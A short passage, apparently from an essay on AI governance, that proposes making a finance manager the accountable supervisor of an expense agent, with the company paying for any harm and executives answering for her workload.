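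The expense agent's supervisor could be the finance manager who is already its named owner. The company would stop assigning her agents when she no longer had time to review them. If an agent caused harm, the company would still pay the injured person. The manager would answer to the company for decisions she had a real chance to make, and the executives who set her workload would answer for the rest.
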